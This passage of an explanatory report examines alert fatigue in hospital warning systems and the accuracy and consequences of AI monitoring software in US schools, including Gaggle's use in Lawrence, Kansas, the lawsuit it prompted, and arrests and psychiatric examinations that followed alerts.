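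Epic disputed the 2021 results. It told reporters that Michigan had used a low threshold, which produces more false positives. It also pointed to a smaller study at a South Carolina health system that linked the model to a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients. The threshold is a weak defence, because the model already missed two-thirds of cases and a higher threshold would have missed more. The area under the ROC curve, which doesn't depend on the threshold, was only 0.63, where 0.5 is chance. The two sides also defined sepsis differently. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes a researcher who calls Epic's definition imprecise because it uses billing codes alone.

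The number of alerts can also jump when the software hasn't changed. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared alerts in the three weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The share of patients who triggered an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. Total alerts rose by 43% even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The Michigan health system switched the alerts off in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many. Some of the extra alerts may have been right, since the remaining patients were sicker on average, but nurses still had to deal with them.

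Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, setting each system's threshold to give 60% sensitivity (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). PPV ranged from 13% to 26%, compared with 7% to 14% for the first version. Although this is an improvement, most of the patients the new version flags don't have sepsis.

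Differences in PPV between hospitals don't depend only on the base rate. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, 1.8% of the visits in the analysis involved sepsis and PPV was 20%. At Michigan the base rate was 4.1%, but PPV was 13% because specificity was 83%, compared with 96% at MetroHealth. Michigan treats more complicated patients, and the model probably flags many of them who don't have sepsis.

PPV is even lower when researchers count each prediction separately. Staff would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis within 12 hours. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the same version of the model had a PPV of 14.5% per hospital stay but about 4% per prediction, which means 24 false alerts for each true one.

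### Do staff respond less?

Prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, dangerous drug combinations and unsuitable doses. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which doctors overrode between 46% and 96% of warnings, meaning they dismissed them and carried on.

A high override rate doesn't prove alert fatigue, though people often cite it as proof, because many overrides are good decisions. Depending on the study, reviewers judged between 29% and 100% of overrides appropriate, often because the patient had taken the drug before without trouble. In one intensive care study, doctors overrode 93% of dose warnings, and 89% of those overrides were appropriate. In a study of outpatients with kidney problems, doctors overrode 78% of dose warnings, and only 29% of those overrides were appropriate.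 Judged by override rate alone, the intensive care doctors would look worse. Five of the studies also looked for harm, and all five reported more adverse drug effects when doctors overrode a warning inappropriately.

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) compared 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City over three and a half years, using 1.27 million reminders about care such as vaccinations and cancer screening. Each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% lower chance of the clinician accepting a reminder. Each rise of five percentage points in the share of repeats (the same reminder for the same patient in the same year) was associated with a 10% lower chance. The study was observational, and ignoring reminders may partly explain the second result, since ignored reminders are likely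 to come back.

A more direct test is to time people's responses. For *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (2015), Bonafide, Lin and colleagues filmed 36 nurses for 210 hours at a children's hospital. Bedside monitors sounded when a patient's heart rate, breathing or blood oxygen left a set range. The researchers called an alarm actionable if it led to treatment or a consultation, or should have. Of the alarms about a patient's condition, 87% in the intensive care unit and 99% on the general ward were not actionable.

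They then measured how long nurses took to answer potentially critical alarms when no clinician was in the room, and grouped the alarms by how many non-actionable alarms the same patient had set off in the previous two hours. The table shows how many minutes passed before nurses had answered half and three-quarters of the alarms.

| Earlier non-actionable alarms | Intensive care, half | Intensive care, three-quarters | Ward, half | Ward, three-quarters |
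|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 | 8.0 | 9.8 | 17.8 |
| 30–79 | 6.3 | 17.8 | 11.6 | 22.4 |
| 80 or more | 16.0 | 28.4 | 8.3 | 57.6 |

In intensive care the median wait rose tenfold. On the ward the median barely changed but the slowest responses took longer, and a quarter of the alarms in the noisiest group went unanswered for nearly an hour. The bottom row is based on only 27 alarms in intensive care and 58 on the ward. Bonafide and colleagues also studied too few nurses to adjust for staffing or for how ill the children were.

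Their larger follow-up did adjust for such things, and the effect disappeared. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) describes the results for 38 nurses, 100 children and 11,745 alarms, of which just 50 were actionable. The number of non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours made no difference to response time. Several other factors did:

| Factor | Minutes to respond | Comparison |
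|---|---|---|
| Alarm for a lethal heart rhythm | 1.2 | 10.4 for other alarms |
| Nurse has only this patient | 3.5 | 10.6 with more than two patients |
| Nurse has under a year's experience | 4.4 | 8.8 with a year or more |
| Patient had an earlier alarm that needed action | 5.5 | 10.7 without one |
| No family in the room | 6.3 | 11.7 with family present |

The larger study deserves more weight, but it doesn't show that false alarms are harmless. When more than 99% of alarms need no action, every nurse on the ward has learned this long before the two-hour window starts, and may learn nothing new from a few dozen more. The slower responses of experienced nurses are consistent with this explanation, but could also reflect better judgement about which alarms can wait.

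In *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025) analysed 396,011 alarms at three Swedish hospitals. Staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm a high-severity alarm and 132 seconds to confirm a low-severity one. An extra 128 alarms an hour slowed the response to high-severity alarms by one second, while only about five extra slowed the response to low-severity alarms by as much. Staff seem to keep responding quickly to the alarms they believe in, even as alarms increase.

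### Overload, distrust and rarity

"Alert fatigue" covers several mechanisms, which call for different remedies. One is overload, in which people have more to read than they have time or attention for. In the study by Ancker and colleagues, how clinicians responded depended on the number of reminders per visit but not on the number of patients or visits, so a busy schedule alone doesn't seem to be the cause. The number of patients per nurse also mattered in the children's hospital. Ancker and colleagues also cite a randomised trial of public health messages, in which each extra message a week cut recipients' odds of remembering the content by 41%.

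One study tested whether people tire of an alert merely because it has become familiar. Only one of six newly introduced reminders showed an early peak in response rates and then a decline. It was for flu vaccination, which patients may already have had elsewhere by late in the season. In another trial, response rates to alerts that asked doctors to recruit patients into research did fall, from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

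Distrust is different, because it depends on how often the alarm has been wrong. Psychologists call this the "cry wolf" effect. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* traces it to engineers setting thresholds very low so as to miss nothing. Most alarms then turn out to be false, and operators respond more slowly or less often. In laboratory experiments, people tend to match their response rate to the alarm's reliability. The hospital results fit this well. Nurses reacted about twice as fast when the patient had already had a real alarm. Clinicians dismissed 88% of a reminder's repeats if they had dismissed it the first time, and 52% if they had accepted it. The effect is not universal. In the driving experiments of *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants ignored the warning sounds whether or not they were reliable.

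Much of this distrust is reasonable, because a ward nurse who assumes that an alarm needs no action is right 99 times in 100. But the same habit delays the response to the one alarm that does need action.

People also miss more targets when targets are rare, even if no alarm has ever misled them. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for targets in images and varied how often a target was there. Volunteers missed 7% of targets when they appeared in half the images and 30% when they appeared in 1%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Players of an airport-screening game spotted 92% of the banned items that appeared more than 1% of the time and 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time (Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*).

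Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 breast scans with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Six radiologists later read the same 100 scans in a session where half showed cancer. Radiologists missed a much higher share of the cancers in normal work than in that session. In Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, Wolfe suggests that rarity may explain about half of the cancers that screening misses. Researchers still disagree about why rarity has this effect. Some think people stop looking too early, while Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, blame drifting attention.

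Of the three, the rarity effect has the firmest support as a cause of missed cases, because misses rise when experimenters lower the base rate. But it concerns people who examine one item after another. For people interrupted by alerts, learned distrust explains more of the evidence than overload does, although the two hospital video studies differ on how quickly distrust builds up.

A content moderator or school reviewer who reads hundreds of flags is searching, so all three mechanisms apply. In the imaginary district, only 3.5% of the reviewer's flags were real, which is well within the range where people start to miss things. Investigators with long queues of reports are in a similar position. A school counsellor who gets alerts between other duties is more like the ward nurse, so the main risks are overload and distrust. A parent might receive two alerts a year about one child, which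 is too few to cause overload. The parent could still come to distrust the alerts, perhaps after a single embarrassing false alarm, but that is an inference from the nurses, and none of these studies tested it.

### What reduces fatigue, and what it costs

The obvious remedy is to remove unnecessary alerts. Ancker and colleagues cite a children's hospital that retired irrelevant drug-interaction warnings, after which pharmacists' override rate fell only modestly, from 93% to 86%. The override rate can't show whether any of the retired warnings would have prevented harm.

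Silencing repeat alerts cuts the volume further. Wong and colleagues simulated a rule that blocked further sepsis alerts for eight hours after the first. The total fell substantially at all four health systems, but PPV stayed low. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* reports that 87% of 565,413 alarms in a Kenyan newborn unit lasted 30 seconds or less. A 30-second delay would therefore have silenced most of them, but staff would have heard each longer alarm 30 seconds late.

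A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more real cases. The hospital in *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* had already tried an alert that produced so many false positives that clinicians disengaged. For its second attempt, the team chose a cut-off meant to avoid this. The false positive rate was below the target of about 7%, but sensitivity was 76%, just short of the intended 80%.

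Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on how people respond to the alerts. In the imaginary district, raising specificity from 95% to 99% cut sensitivity from 90% to about 73% and reduced the counsellor's alerts from 517 to about 115. If the counsellor follows up all 115, the looser setting reaches more students only if the counsellor would act on more than about 81% of the true alerts among the 517. If fatigue pushes the figure below that, the stricter setting helps more students even though the software misses more of them. Hospitals rarely measure how often staff act on true alerts, and testing the software alone cannot measure it.

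Tiered alerts interrupt staff only for the most serious warnings and show the rest less prominently. The Swedish response times suggest that staff prioritize alerts according to such rankings. But a 2026 review, *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, found only single-site studies of tiering, of requiring staff to give reasons for overrides, and of software that learns which alerts to suppress.

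Some hospitals have tried to help staff respond to existing alarms. A manual on alarm management for intensive care nurses raised the share of alarms they handled effectively from 39% to 47% (*Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*). A smartwatch aid for sorting alarms did better, with the median response to actionable alarms falling from 8.1 minutes to 3.3 (*Faster clinical response to the onset of adverse events*). Nurses using it spent about as much time with patients as before. They also answered non-actionable alarms faster, so the gain didn't come from ignoring more of them.

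None of this prevents the misses that happen because targets are rare. Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, including making people work in pairs and slowing them down. Only bursts of images with frequent targets and immediate feedback raised detection, and they also raised false alarms, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) compared a burst of this kind, given to 52 students, with known test cases scattered through the task, given to 50. Both groups found more of the real targets, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. Airports already project fake weapons into X-ray images of luggage, mainly to train and monitor screeners. A moderation team could plant known cases in its queue in the same way, but in the study detection improved mostly for targets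 that resembled the planted ones. Planted messages that say "I want to die" might do little to help a reviewer notice a child who writes indirectly.

### From wards to schools and families

The hospital numbers do not apply directly to schools. The Swedish emergency departments averaged up to one alarm every 30 seconds, and the nurses who were slowest to respond in the children's hospital had heard at least 80 in two hours. No school counsellor faces that, and these studies can't show whether distrust builds up at three alerts a day. But a crisis affected 0.2% of students in the imaginary district, while sepsis affected between 2% and 7% of hospital visits, so false alerts could outnumber true ones by more in schools than in hospitals.

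Nurses also get more reliable feedback than school counsellors. A nurse who walks to the bedside can usually see within a minute whether the child is all right. A counsellor has to ask, and a student in danger may deny it, as some of the patients who screened negative at Johns Hopkins probably did. The counsellor would then record a true alert as false and trust the next one less. Counsellors could therefore come to distrust a system because of correct alerts, whereas nurses' distrust at least reflects how often the alarm has been wrong.

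Responding to an alert is also more disruptive outside a hospital. A nurse's unnecessary visit takes a few minutes and rarely upsets anyone. A counsellor may have to pull a student out of class, call the parents or refer the case to someone else, and a parent may have to confront a child about private messages. This gives people a stronger reason to ignore doubtful alerts. But a parent who isn't used to false alarms may instead treat a 4% chance that their child is suicidal as a certainty.

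A lack of complaints about alert fatigue does not prove that an alert system works. One clinician interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* reported no fatigue from the hospital's alerts because the staff there had stopped relying on them.

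## School monitoring software in Lawrence, Kansas, and other districts

About 1,500 US school districts use one company's software, Gaggle, to monitor roughly 6 million students, according to Associated Press' *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence* (2025). The best public evidence on how often its alerts are right comes from Lawrence, Kansas, where school officials recorded which alerts mattered and reporters obtained the records. Such evidence is scarce because monitoring companies keep their false-alert rates private (Lurye, 2025, *Schools are using AI to spy on students*), so outsiders can see a rate only where a school has done its own count.

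### From a scan to an alert

Most of these products work in roughly the same way, as *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (O'Daffer, Liu and Bloss, 2025) describes. A district buys the software and gives the company access to students' accounts or devices. The software scans what students do there, flags anything that looks worrying, and sends the content to school staff with the student's name. The products differ in how much they scan and in who checks a flag before it reaches the school.

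Gaggle scans students' writing and searches on school-issued devices, and their activity in school accounts on any device, 24 hours a day. When its algorithm flags something, the company's reviewers get a screenshot. They alert the school if they think it might be serious, and phone if the danger looks imminent. If nobody answers, they may ask the police to check on the student, though the Associated Press describes this as rare.

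GoGuardian Beacon monitors more of what happens on a school device, including searches, web pages, email and conversations with AI chatbots. It scans entire web pages as well as what the student types, so a student can set off a flag by reading. According to GoGuardian's *How Beacon Works*, its model learned from examples labelled by people with experience of mental health risks. It sorts flags about suicide and self-harm into five "phases", from researching suicide to actively planning it. Staff who open an alert see the student's browsing from 15 minutes before the event to 15 minutes after. GoGuardian's own staff review only Active Planning alerts, and only for districts that have its round-the-clock service. All other alerts go first to someone at the school.

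Lightspeed Systems says its staff review every flag from its Lightspeed Alert software, using the student's web history, emails and chats, and assign it one of four risk levels. They email the district about high-risk cases and phone about imminent ones. They close flags at the other two levels, which cover homework and jokes, without telling the school.

Bark offers schools a free version. In 2021 more than 2,600 districts used it, covering over 5 million children, according to *Association of Online Risk Factors With Subsequent Youth Suicide-Related Behaviors*. It scans email, documents, messages and browsing on school technology and can alert parents as well as schools.

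O'Daffer and colleagues looked for every company selling such monitoring to US schools and found 14. Ten (71%) reported using AI to flag students' activity, six (43%) having a human review team, and 12 (86%) monitoring students around the clock. These figures come from the companies' websites in the first half of 2024, which do not always match what the companies do. The study does not credit Gaggle with a review team, although the Associated Press and the Lawrence district both describe one, and it does not count GoGuardian among the ten that use AI, so the real figures are probably higher. The study did not measure the number of alerts or how quickly anyone reviewed them, although Lightspeed Systems cites the gap between 71% and 43% as a sign that most tools produce alerts faster than schools can review them.

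### Settings

A district can change how many alerts it gets without changing the classifier. With GoGuardian's Beacon, schools must accept notifications for Active Planning but can turn off the other four phases. GoGuardian's *Alert Phases* gives "I want to die" as an example of Suicide Ideation, the phase for students who express suicidal thoughts without signs of a plan. A school that turned off those four phases would not be notified if a student wrote that sentence. On the Starter plan, which GoGuardian includes with its web filter, Active Planning is the only suicide and self-harm category.

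Turning off a category works much like raising a threshold, so PPV probably rises and some students in difficulty go unnoticed. Beacon also lets schools route alerts by staff member, severity and time of day, snooze them, or pause them over holidays. These settings spare staff some interruptions, but an alert on a Friday night may wait until Monday.

Review by the vendor also lowers the number of alerts, but the school cannot see which flags the vendor closes. Lightspeed's example of a flag its staff would close is a student who jokes about killing himself with a hard workout. Closing the flag is surely right for nearly every such message. But when a reviewer closes a real case by mistake, the school gets no alert, so its records will show fewer false alarms and no extra misses.

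### The rollout in Lawrence

The Lawrence school board approved Gaggle in August 2023 without discussion, in a list of routine items. The software went live on 20 November. According to the Lawrence Journal-World's *New security system that monitors students’ computer use has ‘inundated’ district*, many staff had expected alerts only on "rare occasions". The district's mental health staff had not been trained, and some began getting notifications without knowing what they were. On 11 December the superintendent, Anthony Lewis, apologised to staff for the alerts they had received outside working hours.

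Gaggle sorts what it finds into three levels. "Violations", such as swearing, are logged without an alert. "Questionable Content" triggers a non-urgent alert to the school's administrators, and the most serious level triggers a phone call, a text and an email. In roughly the first month, Gaggle made 408 detections, of which 188 became alerts, nine of them urgent.

About 95% of the alerts that overwhelmed staff were non-urgent by Gaggle's own classification. Switching these off would have cut the total from 188 to nine, but staff would have lost the Questionable Content alerts. These include references to suicide and self-harm without evidence of an immediate threat, when a counsellor might hope to step in early. Lewis proposed holding some notifications until the next workday instead.

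The district said in its defence at the time that its previous system, a keyword filter it kept running alongside Gaggle, was far worse. The filter produced 546,572 detections over the same weeks, about 1,340 for each of Gaggle's. A district spokesperson said most of them were false because the filter could not consider context. The comparison somewhat favours Gaggle, because the filter's total includes every raw keyword match, while Gaggle's includes only what was left after sorting. Still, staff could read 188 alerts, and no school could have read half a million matches in a month.

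In April 2024, officials agreed to exempt student journalists from the scanning, though the students say the district never honoured the agreement. The board renewed the contract six to one that July, and one member said staff had fixed the notification problems (the Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school board approves renewal of Gaggle software* (2024)). The district also adjusted the settings to reduce false alerts after calling in students from a photography class over nudity that was not there.

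### One alert in three

The Associated Press obtained the district's data through a public records request. Lurye reports that Gaggle alerted the district to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months, and that school officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues. More than 200 of these false alarms came from homework.

In round numbers, 800 of the 1,200 alerts were non-issues and 400 were real, which gives a PPV of 33%. The true figure is slightly higher, since the share of non-issues was "almost" two-thirds. If Gaggle had avoided its most obvious kind of error, flagging homework as danger, there would have been about 1,000 alerts and a PPV of 40%, so most alerts would still have been non-issues.

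A person had almost certainly already checked these 1,200 incidents. The Associated Press describes Gaggle's staff as reviewing each screenshot before the company alerts a school. Lawrence Public Schools' *Gaggle Safety Management System* tells parents that "trained safety experts" work alongside the AI. The students who later sued the district describe an initial review by Gaggle's contractors (The Budget (2025), the Lawrence High School newspaper). None of these sources says that a reviewer saw every one of the 1,200, but they agree on the procedure. The PPV of the algorithm and the reviewers combined is therefore one third, and the algorithm's own PPV must be lower unless the reviewers' screening did not improve it. A PPV of one third after human review fits the earlier point that reviewers who see the same short excerpt as the software will share many of its mistakes.

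A PPV of one third is compatible with a very low false-alarm rate per item. Gaggle (2025) says that it reviewed 6.9 billion pieces of student content in the 2024–25 school year and sent 482,203 incidents to districts, or one for every 14,300 items. If two-thirds of those incidents were non-issues, as in Lawrence, the company wrongly alerted schools to about one harmless item in 21,000, a specificity of more than 99.99%. But the average student produces over a thousand items a year, so this means about five false alerts a year for every hundred students.

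The Lawrence figure also depends on what officials counted as an issue, so it does not mean that one alert in three concerned a child in crisis. Gaggle's categories include cyberbullying, pornography, drugs and graphic stories, all much more common than suicide attempts. School officials have said the software detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. If it detected 60, which would match the 5% of alerts that were urgent in the first month, and all were detected within the ten months, then PPV for imminent danger was about 5%.

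Gaggle could also get a much higher figure from the same records by applying its own definitions. Under those definitions, a violent short story is a correct detection of Questionable Content, even if the principal who reads it considers it English homework.

The reference standard was school officials' decisions about which alerts were real. Officials may have recorded a true alert as a non-issue because the student denied it, or a vague worry as real because something about the student seemed off. Researchers at the US Department of Veterans Affairs used death records to check against later events, but nobody did a similar check on the officials' decisions.

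The records don't show Gaggle's sensitivity, because nobody looked into the students it did not flag. Budington asked the district for any audit of the software's accuracy or bias in *Gaggle audits by Kansas' USD 497*. Officials replied in 2024 that they had none and sent a count of alerts by category. Gaggle said it could not answer fully because of its intellectual property, and pointed to a survey in which 95% of its users said it helped keep students safe. Those users see only the alerts, not the missed cases, so they cannot judge sensitivity either.

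If each of the 800 non-issues took half an hour to read, look into and close, together they took up 400 hours of staff time, or ten working weeks, over the ten months. That estimate leaves out the harm to students, which in other districts has included arrest. Officials thought roughly 400 other incidents were worth acting on, and they might never have heard about some of these without the software. Whether the monitoring was worthwhile depends on how serious those 400 incidents were, and the published figures do not break them down.

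### The district's defence and the lawsuit

Lawrence officials argue that the real alerts are worth the false ones, though they have never claimed that most alerts are right. Lewis said that some alerts had saved students' lives. Lurye quotes a board member, Anne Costello, telling a July 2024 meeting that "sometimes you have to look at the trade for the greater good". Defenders of suicide prediction make the same argument when they accept a low PPV. In both cases, the argument holds only if a false alarm does little harm.

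On 1 August 2025, nine current and former students, including several from the school newspapers, sued the district in federal court. They argue that scanning every student's files without suspicion violates the First Amendment's protection of speech and the press and the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches. They also allege that the software intercepted messages in which students were asking teachers or counsellors for help, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district sued in federal court* (2025). If so, some alerts delayed the contact with adults that they were meant to prompt.

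The Gaggle contract ended that summer, and the district switched to a similar product, ManagedMethods, without an announcement or a board vote. It uses the new software only within students' Google accounts, and only to look for self-harm, violence and inappropriate images (Lawrence Journal-World's *School district replaces Gaggle with new monitoring software without board vote*). These limits should mean fewer alerts, but because the district changed both the software and what it looks for, a drop would be weak evidence of which product is more accurate.

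The district argued that the switch should end the case, but in April 2026 Judge Kathryn Vratil disagreed because the district was still doing what the students objected to. The Lawrence Times' *Lawrence school district must answer record requests from plaintiffs* reports that Vratil let the constitutional claims against the district go ahead, but dismissed graduated students' claims and removed the school board and two administrators as defendants. The district now says it needs such software partly to comply with the Children's Internet Protection Act, a federal law on internet safety in schools.

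Vratil also found that the district had broken the state's open records law by stalling student journalists who asked about the change of software. *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit* (Schneider, 2026) reports that the district must pay more than $113,000 of the students' legal fees. The main case is set for a jury trial on 4 January 2027. The jury will decide whether the monitoring was lawful, and it could do so without deciding how accurate the software is.

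### Alert counts in other districts

Several other districts and companies have published alert counts, but none has published the share that turned out to be right.

| Who | Product | Count | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawrence, Kansas, ten months | Gaggle | over 1,200 | Incidents sent to the district |
| Vancouver, Washington, year to October 2024 | Gaggle | nearly 2,200 | Students with at least one alert |
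| Owasso, Oklahoma, 2023–24 | Gaggle | close to 1,000 | Alerts sent to the district |
| Polk County, Florida, four years | Gaggle | nearly 500 | Alerts that reached the school safety programme |
| New Franklin, Missouri, since 2022 | Bark | "hundreds of thousands" | Everything Bark logged, apparently |
| All Beacon customers, 2025 | GoGuardian Beacon | over 122,000 | Active Planning alerts |

In Vancouver, Gaggle flagged about 10% of students. A perfect system might flag more, because 14% of US high-school students in CDC's 2025 survey said they had seriously considered suicide in the previous year, and Gaggle also looks for bullying, violence and drugs. The Associated Press found many serious alerts there, along with false alarms such as an essay on the importance of consent. At the Vancouver School of Arts and Academics, about one student in four had an alert. Its students may be more troubled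 than others or may simply write more fiction, and the alert count doesn't show which.

One Vancouver counsellor told reporters that three or four alerts arrive each month and that the district contacts parents immediately about half of them. This is the closest figure to a PPV for Vancouver, but it comes from one person, and contacting a parent does not establish that the child was in danger.

New Franklin's figure needs more caution. The Pitch's *Some Missouri schools use AI, digital tools to prevent suicides* reports that the district has about 400 students and has generated hundreds of thousands of alerts since 2022, but it gives no exact number. Even 200,000 alerts over three school years would be about 370 every school day, or nearly one per student, which is too many for anyone to respond to. The district's technology director describes looking for patterns and for students who trigger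 alerts more often than others, which suggests that most of these alerts are flags in a log and only a few lead to any action. They are more like the half-million keyword matches from Lawrence's old filter than like Gaggle's 1,200 incidents.

Polk County has more than 100,000 students, and its safety programme received about 125 alerts a year, or one for every 800 students. New Franklin's rate per student is more than 100,000 times as high. Nearly all of that gap must come from what each district counts and at what stage, because differences between Missouri and Florida teenagers could not explain it.

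GoGuardian's own figures do not give a PPV. GoGuardian (2026) reports more than 122,000 Active Planning alerts in 2025, of which the company escalated more than 7,000, and also counts over 50,000 alerts for threats and violence. The 122,000 may be 22,000, because footnote numbers run into other figures in the same brochure. The escalated share would be about 6% with the higher count and 32% with the lower, but it is not a PPV because only districts with the round-the-clock service get escalations. Many of the other alerts therefore went straight to school staff, who may have found them just as serious. The company does not say how many students Beacon covers, so a rate per student cannot be calculated either. Schools can tell GoGuardian whether an alert was accurate, so the company presumably has the data for a PPV as judged by schools, but in its marketing it claims only that Beacon drastically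 reduces false positives.

Most outside evidence on GoGuardian concerns its general filter rather than Beacon. Kate Prince and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, analysed tens of thousands of flags from several schools, mainly on websites that the filter had marked as harmful. They found that false positives far outnumbered correct flags, and that the flagged material included college websites, counselling pages and news sites. The group suspects that Beacon is not much better but had no data to show it.

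These numbers are a poor basis for ranking the districts or products, even after dividing by enrolment. A low count might mean an accurate classifier, a strict reviewer, few categories switched on, or a system that misses most children in trouble. A high count might mean an inaccurate classifier or more distress among students. Gaggle's national totals are also hard to interpret. In 2020–21 the company sent out about 140,000 alerts on more than 5 million students, according to the Lawrence Journal-World, which is under 3 for every 100 students. In 2024–25 the rate was about 8 per 100. Students may have become unhappier or done more of their writing in school accounts, or the company may have changed what it passes on. Distinguishing these explanations would require the share of alerts that were correct in each year, which Gaggle has not published.

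### Who answers the alerts

The fullest review of the evidence is a 2023 report by Ayer, Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND, a US research institute, also published as *Artificial Intelligence-Based Student Activity Monitoring for Suicide Risk* (2024). They interviewed parents, advocates and school staff, and concluded that the software could be useful for finding students at risk. But they found only "scant evidence" of benefits or risks, and no comprehensive research on its effect on suicide prevention. Interviewees also worried about the lack of research on accuracy, according to K-12 Dive, an education news site. In January 2025 the American Academy of Pediatrics likewise said in *Monitoring Software for Suicide Risk in Schools* that there was too little data to know how well these tools identify students at risk, though it relied partly on RAND's report.

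RAND was also concerned about what happens after an accurate alert. Boudreaux told the Associated Press that issuing more alerts will not improve suicide prevention if a school has too few mental health counsellors. That shortage is often why schools buy the software. RAND's *Schools Let AI Spy on Kids with Hopes of Preventing Suicide* (2024) describes administrators turning to monitoring because they lack money and staff. The districts most drawn to the software are therefore likely to be the least able to follow up on its alerts.

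Kansas law requires a parent's consent before a school gives a student a mental health evaluation, so Lawrence staff who received an alert about suicidal thoughts could do little until they had reached the family. Gordon-Ross, the board member who had pushed for Gaggle, said the district had not worked through such questions with staff before the launch.

Vancouver's school district agreed to pay Gaggle $328,036 for three school years, which the Associated Press compares to the cost of employing one extra counsellor. The software can scan the writing of some 22,000 students, which one counsellor could not do, but the district still needs someone to talk to the 2,200 students the software flagged.

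## What happens to students who are flagged

Districts buy monitoring software so that an adult will talk to a student in trouble, but some alerts have ended in an arrest, an involuntary psychiatric examination or armed police at a family's door. A false alarm can frighten a student who was in no danger or get them punished. More accurate software would reduce this harm but not two others. A correct flag can do harm if the response is a bad one, such as telling parents something the student had kept from them, and students who are never flagged may write less openly and ask for less help because they know they are being monitored.

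### An arrest over a joke

In August 2023 a 13-year-old girl at Fairview Middle School in Tennessee was chatting with friends through her school email account, which the school monitored with Gaggle. They teased her about her tan and called her "Mexican", though she isn't. When one of them asked about her plans for Thursday, she wrote "on Thursday we kill all the Mexico's". Police arrested her that morning. According to Lurye, the girl's family says that officers interrogated and strip-searched her, that she spent the night in a cell, and that her parents could not speak to her until the next day. A court later confined her to her home for eight weeks, required her to have a psychological evaluation and sent her to an alternative school for 20 days.

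The girl's mother called the comments "wrong" and "stupid", so the alert was correct if Gaggle was meant to detect offensive messages. As a warning of violence, it was a false alarm, and anyone who read the preceding messages could have seen that.

Tennessee had passed a law that year requiring schools to tell the police immediately about any threat of mass violence against a school. Under a rule like that, a school has to treat an alert the same way whether its PPV is 2% or 90%. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, said the school system had not used the product as intended and should have treated the joke as a "teachable moment". Gaggle did not make the arrest, but a company that sells alerts to schools in Tennessee can foresee that they will report a message like this one to the police.

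Automated flags from social media platforms, as well as from school software, can lead to arrests. A Florida lawyer told Lurye about a teenage client who joked about school shootings on a private Snapchat story. Snapchat's automated detection picked up the joke, the company told the FBI, and police arrested the girl at school within hours.

### Police in the middle of the night

Reason's *Does Spying on Laptops Really Prevent High School Suicides?* recounts a case from a *New York Times* investigation in which police woke a 16-year-old girl and her family in the middle of the night after software alerted school staff to a poem she had written years earlier. She was in no danger, but the visit shook her. "It's not like they sent a social worker," her father said. The poem may well have described real distress when she wrote it, so the software could have interpreted it correctly and still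 been wrong about her risk that night.

The guidance counsellor told the girl's mother that she felt she had to call the police, because she could not have forgiven herself if the girl had come to harm. Fear of missing a real case made her overreact, the opposite of what alert fatigue does. In the imaginary district, 3.5% of alerts were right, so if it sent police to every student it flagged, 28 of every 29 visits would be to a student who was not in crisis.

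The investigation also shows how false alarms affect staff. In one Missouri district, students described being flagged for messages about hunting trips and for research into the Ku Klux Klan. An administrator arrived at work one day to 26 alerts from students researching suicide for a class. The district's director of counselling, Talmage Clubbs, said the alerts took up about a quarter of his working hours and about a third of the other counsellors'. He said it was hard to switch the software off, even over the summer, because somebody might die as a result. Hurkadli and Stewart warn in *As surveillance grows, student privacy protections lag* that monitoring can bring police in too early and so undermine the safety it is supposed to provide.

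### Seventy-two examinations in Polk County

Over four years, the school safety programme in Polk County, Florida, received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts, which led to 72 involuntary hospitalisation cases under the Baker Act, or about one for every seven alerts. The Baker Act is a state law that lets the authorities require a mental health evaluation for people who pose a risk to themselves or others.

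The 14% counts officials' decisions, so it isn't a PPV, and the published figures don't include what the clinicians concluded. If 5% of the alerts concerned a student in imminent danger, which was the rough estimate for Lawrence, then 25 students were in danger and at least 47 of the 72 examinations were unnecessary. If the true share was 15% and officials picked out the right students every time, then all 72 examinations were necessary and three more students should have had one. The published numbers are consistent with both scenarios. Some of the 72 students might also have come to an adult's attention without Gaggle.

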